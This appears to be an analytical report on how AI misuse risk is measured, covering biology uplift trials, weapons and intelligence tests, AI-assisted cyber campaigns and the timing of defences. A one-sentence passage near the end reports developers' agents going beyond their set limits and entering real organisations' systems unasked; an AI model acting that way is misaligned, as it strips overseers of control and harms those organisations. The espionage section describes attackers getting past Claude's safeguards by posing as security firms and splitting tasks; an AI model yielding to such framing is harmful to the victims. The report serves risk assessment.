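Mythos Preview was the first 2026 model with results. In a virology planning trial, people using it made an average of 4.3 critical errors, while those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview in an agentic setup. The participants in Anthropic's trials for this model were biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise, according to *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the same system card. The trial therefore measured how much the model helped trained scientists, and it doesn't extend the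 2025 results for novices.

Critical errors fell from 6.6 to 4.3 between two models, a clear improvement on a task that is closer to misuse than an exam is. Every plan could still fail, since a single critical error can be enough. In a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, expert graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and could credibly have been carried out.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in a defensive exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants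 thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that models can replace some specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model added, and people are poor judges of what they could have done without a tool they have just used.

In 2023 Anthropic called for measuring how much models speed up harmful work compared with a search engine, first with current models and then with each new generation. Three years later, several trials are public, but they don't form such a series because the participants and tasks changed from one trial to the next.

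### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only large public trial in which people did the physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were given no protocol or training in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

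Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so filtering can't explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

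The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people using AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI models seemed to help more with the individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

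At the low end of the interval, 0.74, the models would make success about a quarter less likely, and at the high end, 2.62, they would make it more than twice as likely. If 10% of novices would succeed at some task with the internet alone, the interval is compatible with a success rate of about 7% to 26% with models. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial doesn't show uplift. But it doesn't rule out a doubling either, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying. The pooled statistical model puts the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%, but Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis after they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

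Very large effects look unlikely for the models of mid-2025, since a fivefold uplift is well outside the interval. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in such a trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The trial was uninformative mainly because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that, with 6.6% succeeding unaided, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

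How participants used the models helps explain the gap between exam scores and laboratory results. Novices could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they needed the model to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, but it often made mistakes that a beginner couldn't detect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are better learned by watching someone than by reading. People who used the models more didn't do better in the cell-growing task. Their belief that the models were helping fell during the eight weeks.

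Users with the skill to test a model's suggestions may get much more from it than novices do. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a harmless procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of real experiments, and OpenAI reported that the procedure became 79 times as efficient. This is a developer's account of a single procedure and isn't evidence about novices, but it shows that a laboratory trial limited to novices can miss a large benefit to skilled users.

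The trial used models that are now old. Most participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Exam scores and planning results have improved since then, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that misled the novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and say that specialised biology tools and better interfaces could change it. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. No comparable trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

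### What developers conclude

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capability into two levels. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and use, known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches "CB-2" if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 and several of its predecessors as having CB-1 capabilities, and judges that none has reached CB-2.

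In the summary of the September system card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but it is less definite in the detailed section. There it writes that it is difficult to say so with full confidence, that it has treated earlier models this way "conservatively", and that the test results support the view that the model "may" cross the threshold. Hong and colleagues' trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with precautionary safeguards in May 2025, but the trial's interval is too wide to support or undermine that decision.

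To decide whether a model has reached CB-2, Anthropic relies mostly on a small number of specialists rather than on any single score. They spend time with the model, develop scenarios with it, and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert Anthropic has consulted has yet rated a model at 4. The biologists found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had original ideas, presented guesses as figures, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans, which is consistent with what happened to the novices in the laboratory.

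Anthropic also compares models with skilled people on computational design tasks. One task has results from 57 human participants, which makes it a firmer reference point than the ratings. But it tests only one narrow skill, so Anthropic still relies on the ratings to judge strategy and originality.

The evidence is weaker for chemistry than for biology, although Anthropic assesses them together. All the automated tests in the September system card concern biology. Three experts rated Mythos 5.1 on chemical weapons. Two thought it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. These ratings are too far apart to support a trend, and they might reflect how each expert used the model more than what the model can do.

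The definition of CB-2 has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that under Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, a model must "functionally substitute" for experts to reach the threshold, where previously it had only to "significantly help". In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which comes close to the earlier wording. When a company redefines a threshold as its models approach it, its verdicts become hard to compare over time. There may still be good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague enough that a good search engine might qualify. Anthropic did at least give Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

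Anthropic did not ask for an outside audit of the August report, according to The Next Web, and no outside body appears to have publicly confirmed the CB-1 or CB-2 judgments on Mythos 5.1. Such checks are feasible. SecureBio says it has assessed several models for biological risk before their release, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In cyber operations, AISI could test OpenAI's claim about the Critical threshold on its own cyber range. Without a similar check in biology, readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what a handful of experts thought.

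### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, does its own red teaming of Claude. Anthropic can't do this work alone because much of the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous answer is classified. The company shared methods from its red teaming for other weapons risks, and the NNSA adapted them for its classified tests.

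The nuclear testers are probably better qualified than those in any other field, and they don't sell AI, but the public learns almost nothing from their work. To judge a trend, an outsider would need to know at least what the test measured and how two models from different dates performed on it. Anthropic's announcement of the partnership gave no scores. Its later system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has one heading for radiological and nuclear risks, on a page that also covers chemical risks, and ten headings for the biology results. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has no heading for nuclear risks.

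There are good reasons for the secrecy. The questions would show a weapon-builder what matters, and the ones that models got wrong would show which knowledge is still hard to find. But the NNSA could probably publish a rougher result, such as whether a new model knows more than the last one, without revealing either. The absence of published warnings is weak evidence of safety, because officials might well classify an alarming result.

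### Intelligence work and conventional weapons

Public testing in these two fields is very recent. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* reported results for several of the company's own models and for open-weight models from Chinese developers, including Kimi K3.

The intelligence tasks concern finding people. In one, models had to read simulated social media posts and work out which accounts belonged to the same person. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on material that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. In another, models had to work out, without searching the web, where 6,000 real photographs were taken. In a third, they had to locate the homes of 1,697 real people using a week of each person's posts from 2010.

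The weapons tasks concern software for small drones. A model writes flight code, tests it in a simulator, and revises it based on the results, using a limited number of flights. The goals are to strike a vehicle, to drop a payload on a target, and to navigate when satellite signals are missing or false.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photos: median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
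| Locating authors: median error | 20.1 km | 20.9 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Striking a parked, easily visible vehicle | 70% | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Striking a vehicle, all nine settings | 13% | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The photograph results are the most striking, given that elite players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of about 151 km. Anthropic treats this comparison as a rough guide because the players saw street scenes and could look around. The models' accuracy in locating authors varied more than the medians imply. At least one model placed 135 of the people (8%) within a kilometre of home, but most of those had mentioned a street, a venue or a campus building. Anthropic checked whether the models had memorised this old dataset and found no sign of it.

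In the drone tasks, the models did well in easy conditions and much worse in hard ones. Almost no strikes on camouflaged or evading vehicles succeeded, though Mythos Preview dropped its payloads within five metres of a camouflaged, zig-zagging car on 53% of flights. No model succeeded at the hardest navigation setting. The drone tasks therefore still have plenty of room to measure progress, which the VCT no longer has.

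Anthropic's figures don't establish its claim that these fields show the same upward trajectory as cyber operations. The figures come from a single round of testing, and they differ mostly between larger and smaller models. Where models of the same class can be ordered by age, the older one often did better, as when Mythos Preview beat Mythos 5 at locating photographs and at striking vehicles. Opus 5, a newer model, did best on the vehicle task but was far behind both Mythos models at locating photographs. A trend may appear once Anthropic has repeated the tests on later models.

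Anthropic also acknowledges that it didn't measure uplift directly. The drone tests took place entirely in simulation and have no human scores for comparison, so we don't know how a competent engineer would have done with the same number of flights. The social media material was artificial and sometimes repetitive. The models also had no human partner and, in the drone tasks, no internet access, which held them back. Anthropic uses the results to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, which would also handicap some of its competitors. That is a reason to want someone else to run the tests, though several Claude models scored poorly, so the company probably didn't design them simply to impress.

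### How the fields compare

To establish a public trend, researchers must run the same test on successive models and publish the results. For the trend to be useful, the test must also resemble the harmful act. The four fields differ greatly in how well they meet each condition.

| Field or method | Repeated public measure | Results so far | How close to the harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes, AISI's time horizon and cyber ranges | Many models, with several estimates of the doubling time | Close: real attacks on simulated networks without active defenders |
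| Biology, exams | Yes, the VCT | Models from 2024 to 2026, with little change since April 2026 | Distant: written questions about laboratory problems |
| Biology, planning | Barely | Several small trials of different designs, and one comparison of two Claude models | Intermediate: a plan that nobody carries out |
| Biology, laboratory | No | One large trial, with mid-2025 models | Fairly close: real laboratory skills with a harmless virus, but no acquisition or use |
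| Chemistry | No | Ratings by two or three experts per model | Distant: opinions about a model's advice |
| Nuclear and radiological | None in public | None in public | Unknown |
| Intelligence work | Possible, if Anthropic repeats its tests | One round with several models | Close for locating real people, less so for simulated accounts |
| Conventional weapons | Possible, if Anthropic repeats its tests | One round with several models | Intermediate: working software, but no hardware |

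Cyber operations are the only field with both a long series of measurements and a realistic test, largely because software attacks are easy to rehearse and need no materials. In biology, there are fewer results for tests that more closely resemble the harmful act. A model can take an exam in minutes, whereas the laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 people. The first premise of the case for acting early is that measured capability is rising fast. The evidence supports this well for cyber operations. In biology, it held for exam knowledge until early 2026, and there are signs of it in planning. Laboratory work has only one measurement, which cannot show a trend.

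The trend in cyber operations can't fill these gaps, because biology may not follow it a year or two behind. A model that writes better code is directly better at attacking software, but a person who gets better advice still has to grow the cells. The gaps aren't reassuring either, since a trial as small as Hong and colleagues' could easily have missed a real effect. Repeating that trial with current models would show the direction in biology better than another set of exam scores, but at 2025 success rates it would need about 500 participants to detect even a doubling of the success rate.

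## From test results to real harm

A model that does well on a test leads to real harm only if many other things also happen. Suppose a criminal wants to use a model to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The model has to be able to carry out the attack in a test, and then on a real network, with its forgotten machines and perhaps a security team. The criminal has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards, actually try the attack, and collect the money without getting caught. Someone making a biological weapon would also have to obtain materials, master the laboratory work, pay for everything and keep it secret. Finally, the target's defences have to fail, and a hospital with good backups might lose a day's work instead of a month's.

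AISI's cyber ranges test the attack itself under some realistic conditions, and the virology exam tests a smaller part of what an attacker needs. Neither can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many hospitals keep good backups.

### Why risk does not rise in step with scores

The table describes an invented biological attack with four steps. Each percentage is an attacker's chance of completing a step after completing the ones above it, so multiplying them gives the chance of completing all four.

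| Step | At first | With better plans | With better plans and easier laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a workable plan | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Obtaining the materials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Avoiding detection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 0.125% | 0.24% | 11.9% |

Suppose a new model scores 75% on a planning test where the previous one scored 15%. That fivefold rise increases an attacker's chance of making a workable plan only from 50% to 95%, because half of all attackers could already make one using books and the internet. The chance of completing all four steps slightly less than doubles. Even perfect plans couldn't raise it above 0.25%, because almost everyone still fails in the laboratory.

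If the laboratory work then becomes much easier, through a better model or automated equipment, the overall chance rises fiftyfold. Anyone watching only the planning scores would get no warning, because planning hasn't changed. Earlier progress in planning that looked harmless also becomes more dangerous. The better plans add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance while the laboratory work is hard, but nearly six once it is easy.

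The example favours the sceptics in one way, because only one step improves at a time. A model that doubled the attacker's original chance of success at every step would raise the overall chance sixteenfold, to 2%, even though the laboratory work would still be very hard.

The chance of harm also depends on the number of attempts. A hacker with a 1% chance against each target has a 63% chance of at least one success after attacking 100 unrelated targets. Another attempt takes a hacker little time or money, while someone growing a pathogen might need months and new supplies for each one.

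### The normal-technology argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out the best-known sceptical view of how fast AI will change the world. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't claiming that AI is unimportant. Their claim that AI is normal is part description of present AI, part prediction and part advice on how to treat it.

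The prediction depends on separating better methods, useful applications, and adoption, which people often confuse but which progress at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields adoption lags decades behind technical capability, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. They also argue that benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure. A rising score shows that methods are improving, but is a bad guide to effects in the world. In a presentation of the same argument, Narayanan stressed the big gap between models and products.

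The point about benchmarks applies readily to misuse, but the point about slow adoption applies only partly. A hospital may need years to approve a diagnostic tool because it faces regulators, lawsuits and committees, but a criminal gang faces none of these when it installs a new attack tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes one example, a framework that directs several AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Its creator published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and according to the FBI, attackers were using it by August. Slow adoption may even make matters worse, because a hospital that is slow to approve diagnostic tools is probably also slow to replace its old software.

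Criminals face delays too, because they have to learn the tool, find buyers for stolen data and avoid arrest. But nothing suggests these delays last decades.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* raises a different objection to the reasoning. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and even that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, but denies that a gradual start makes a technology normal. As the invented attack above shows, total risk can stay almost flat while several steps get easier, then rise abruptly when the last hard step becomes easier too. This gives the objection force, though the possibility of a jump isn't evidence that one is coming.

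### Doubts about Mythos

According to ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), METR's chart showed Mythos Preview completing software tasks that would take people 16 hours, and forecasters in the spring of 2026 worried that the model's abilities exceeded what the test could measure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told them to calm down. In *PLEASE DO NOT PANIC about the Mythos/METR graph* (2026), he agreed that there had been real progress but pointed out that the chart uses a 50% success rate, which is far below 90% or 99%. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a summary of his longer post, he also argues that software tasks don't represent human abilities in general, and that some of the gains may come from combining models with conventional symbolic tools.

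The 50% bar is a serious problem for a company that wants a model to handle its accounts, but a smaller one for an attacker, who can tolerate failing half the time if failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed. AISI also found much the same growth rate at 80% reliability. Marcus's complaint about software tasks is strong when someone uses the chart to predict biological attacks, but much weaker for cyber attacks, which largely consist of software tasks. Whether the model or its symbolic tools found a flaw makes little difference to the victim.

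People who defend networks raise a more practical doubt. Lindner, a security practitioner quoted in Fortune (2026), said that his field finds vulnerabilities every day and has "a pile of them that we just don't fix". He thought finding more doesn't really change anything. He noted that over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, and that the model does little about social engineering, in which hackers trick employees into letting them in.

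Lindner is probably right that finding flaws was never the main bottleneck for defenders. But attackers may have left the backlog of unfixed flaws he describes alone because exploiting them took skilled labour. If so, a model that supplies that labour makes the backlog more dangerous, even if it finds no new flaws.

### Skill that people cannot write down

Scholars of weapons programmes expect the chain to hold for a more specific reason, tacit knowledge. This is skill that people learn through practice and can't fully put into words, such as seeing that a cell culture is about to fail. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They concluded that the designers' judgement mattered so much that the ability to build nuclear weapons could partly disappear if a generation stopped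 practising it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a related argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Materials and published methods weren't enough without experienced teams and competent management, and secrecy made it harder for colleagues to learn from one another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s caused no known deaths.

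On this view, a model trained on every paper still lacks much of what matters, and so does its user. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them, which fits this view well.

The usual reply is that models can now help with troubleshooting as well as summarize papers, and troubleshooting is much of what a novice would otherwise need an experienced colleague for. The virology exam consists largely of troubleshooting questions, and the models beat most experts on it. This weakens the tacit-knowledge argument but doesn't defeat it, because a user still has to notice what went wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the correction by hand. The help therefore probably lowers the barrier for trained people sooner than for beginners.

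The barrier is lower in software. An exploit that fails usually does so within seconds, often with an error message that the attacker can paste back into the model, and the attacker has no culture to grow and nothing to buy. Hackers' experience is also easier to pass on to a model, because much of their tacit knowledge leaves written traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with a plug-in that gives a model a digest of more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The plug-in is meant to make the model examine code as an experienced expert would.

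The same report finds that attackers mostly use models as ordinary customers do, for research and troubleshooting. The effect on harm is hard to measure because nobody records which intrusions would have stalled without the models' advice.

### The first documented campaigns

Real attacks can test both sides' arguments, although the accounts usually come from companies that sell AI or security products. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using the company's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state, succeeded against a handful.

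Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

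This case shows several links of the chain. The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that each seemed innocent. Claude's unreliability was an obstacle. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic eventually detected the attack and banned the accounts over ten days, but by then the group had stolen data.

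The 80–90% figure is the share of the work done by AI, and it is easy to misread as a measure of uplift. A well-resourced state group could presumably have assigned its own hackers to the same targets, and the tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones. Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces that would let outsiders check the account. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if security teams followed the report's advice to adopt AI. The report is good evidence that a model can do most of the labour of an intrusion, but it provides little evidence of how many intrusions would not have happened without AI.

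In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and they had planned to use it on a large scale. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw. The evidence is mostly the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. That makes AI involvement likely, but it can't show how much the model contributed to the discovery. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own Gemini model.

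There is no recorded harm from this exploit. The bypass was useful only to an attacker who already had a valid username and password. Google says its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with it. If so, the attackers failed at an ordinary practical step despite having a capability that few criminals had before.

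### How autonomous was the Taiwan intrusion?

Governments had already been victims by then. The security company Trend Micro says leaked conversations show that a group used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, and stole data from some of them.

The July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan attracted more attention because of a claim that AI agents had acted autonomously. Dream, an Israeli AI company, said it had recovered the attacking agents' complete workspace and reconstructed what they did. According to Dream's figures in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records over four days. The head of the Taiwan Network Information Center called it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government.

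Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave a different account, in which its investigators found a hybrid approach that combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, also pointed to human involvement, saying somebody still had to choose whom to attack. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't determine how much the agents did alone. The ministry's account deserves more weight on this question because the ministry investigated the affected systems and wasn't promoting a security product. But it had a reason to play down the damage, and it said the agencies had successfully handled the incident.

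Reports also differ on how far the attackers got. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the attackers expanded their operations to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. For the nuclear agency, Dream's own account mentions only a scan for vulnerabilities, not a break-in. Neither account describes any physical damage. The attackers' internal messages were in simplified Chinese, which suggests but doesn't prove a link to China.

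Whether the attack was fully autonomous matters less for misuse than the headlines suggested, because an intrusion that needs ten minutes of a person's time takes barely more effort than one that needs none.

### The wave of late 2026

ARTEX made such tools widely available. It has no model of its own and can work with Claude, GPT or several Chinese models. In the copies that attackers controlled, the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common, partly because they showed no guardrails when a user described the work as security testing. The creator took the original down on 8 October, but Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that other users had already copied the project more than 12,000 times.

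The FBI said in a November alert that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. It linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people, and also described an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. In that attack, hackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, though some reports said that they had gained access to that many. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* cites a security company's count of at least 162 compromised, or about 7%. The same article reports that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine.

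These success rates are low, and both are minimum counts, but they show that attackers who can easily repeat an attack across many targets can succeed even when each attempt will probably fail. ARTEX doesn't protect its users from arrest. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, carried out mostly with the tool, but only after the gang had stolen about 8.2 million records.

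The claims about American government bodies need more care. The firmest statement comes from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which said it had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). It would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Many departments disclosed breaches in the same weeks, but those breaches didn't necessarily involve AI.

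On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to enter systems used by the CIA and the FBI, according to the Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denied it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the FBI's alert had not connected ARTEX to these breaches or blamed China, and that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information. The CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing public sources. The following day the FBI issued another warning about AI-enabled attacks on government, but it named no agencies or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Officials attributed most of that autumn's outages to technical faults.

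The clearest disruption was at the Department of Agriculture. HeadTopics' *US Officials Link China-Backed Hackers to AI-Driven Attacks* reports that staff reset every database password after a November breach and that employees lost access to systems that track farm loans and aid. This is real harm, though far from a catastrophe. The link to ARTEX relies on unnamed officials.

Some of the most alarming claims have the least evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had used a Chinese model in cyber attacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker notes that he offered no evidence for the model's role, and Chinese state media denied it. Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 statement about classified systems is also unconfirmed, so it can't serve as an example of harm.

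### What AI added

CISA said that the new frameworks don't change hackers' tactics but let them work faster and against more targets. This is roughly what the normal-technology view would predict of a powerful new tool. Faster attacks on more targets are still enough to cause more harm, since the number of attempts is one of the links between test results and real harm. Greig reports that incident-response firms saw between 30% and 100% more breaches over a month in late 2026 than a year earlier. The increase may have several causes, and the firms' figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would at most have doubled breaches in a year when AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks much more than doubled.

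The attacks also confirm a weakness in AISI's results for Zero Energy, a range without active defenders. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that can set off alarms. But the attack may be over before anyone organises a response. Large banks can usually afford staff who respond within a few hours, while a school or a small supplier often can't.

When developers tested their own agents in 2026, some went beyond the limits set for them and entered real organisations' systems. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so these incidents weren't misuse and can't show what criminals would choose to do or could afford. But they do show that models can beat more than simulations, because these were live systems that nobody had prepared as a test.

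## How timing works when a capability grows exponentially

The attacks of 2026 show that models already help real intruders, but not when a later model will do something much worse, such as breaking into a well-defended hospital network by itself. Anyone who wants a defence ready by then has to estimate the date from how fast the capability is growing.

### The arrival date and the start date

Suppose the best models now have capability C₀, serious danger begins at a threshold C*, and capability doubles every D months. After t months it will be C₀ × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to C* and solving for t gives the wait until the arrival date:

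T = D × log₂(C*/C₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold. If the threshold is eight times the present level, models are three doublings away, or 24 months if the doubling time D is eight months.

Work on a defence with a lead time of L months must start by T − L. If T − L is negative, that date has already passed. At the start date, capability still has L/D doublings to go, so it is only 2^(−L/D) of the threshold. The table uses a lead time of 24 months as an illustration, because real lead times differ between measures. Its third column uses an eight-hour time horizon as the threshold.

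| Doubling time | Capability when work must start | Time horizon at that point | Delay if work starts at half the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12.5% of the threshold | 1 hour | 16 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.9% | 14 minutes | 19 months |
| 4 months | 1.6% | 7.5 minutes | 20 months |

A capability at half the threshold is only one doubling away from it. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, two years of preparation begun at that point would finish about 19 months after models cross the threshold. By then, if the trend has held, models would be at about 17 times the threshold.

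When a capability grows exponentially, action taken in time looks premature. On the day a project starts, a critic can test the best model, watch it fail at any task longer than 15 minutes, and truthfully report that it is nowhere near dangerous. That report would be true whether the danger were two years away or never came, so looking premature doesn't show whether a project is well timed or pointless.

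### How errors carry over

Nobody has established what time horizon a model needs before it gives an attacker serious help. If a planner's estimate is wrong by a factor of k, the arrival date moves by D × log₂(k), where D is the doubling time in months. For example, if the planner assumes eight hours but two hours is enough, the danger comes two doublings early, which is 16 months at D = 8, 9.4 months at D = 4.7 and 8 months at D = 4.

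A mistake about the present level has the same effect, though some of these mistakes are small. In March 2026 METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is at most about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks at D = 4. Other disagreements are much larger. Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) and concluded that its 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. He argues that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR replied with a reanalysis that roughly doubled the horizons. Taken at face value, the two results differ by a factor of about 20. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, that difference moves the arrival date by a year and a half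 if the threshold stays the same.

An error in the doubling time, unlike an error in the threshold, matters less as models approach the threshold. If five doublings remain, assuming a doubling time of eight months when it is really 4.7 makes the forecast date more than 16 months too late. If one doubling remains, the same mistake makes it 3.3 months too late. Once models are close, a better estimate of where the danger begins therefore improves the forecast much more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

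When a capability grows faster, an error in the estimated threshold shifts the date by fewer months, but the warning time shrinks in the same proportion. The time needed to build a defence does not shrink. If officials start to pay attention when models reach an eighth of the supposed threshold, they expect three doublings of warning, which is 24 months at D = 8 and 14 at D = 4.7. If the true threshold is a quarter of what they supposed, they lose two of those doublings and have eight months left at the slower rate or less than five at the faster one.

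### A worked example

AISI's published figures for cyber tasks allow a concrete calculation. It is only illustrative, because it starts from one model, and it is not a forecast by AISI.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. At AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months, that would take about 39 months, until December 2028. At its later estimate of 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months, until August 2027. To be ready by then, a defence with a two-year lead time would have to start by December 2026 on the first estimate and by August 2025 on the second, a month before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released.

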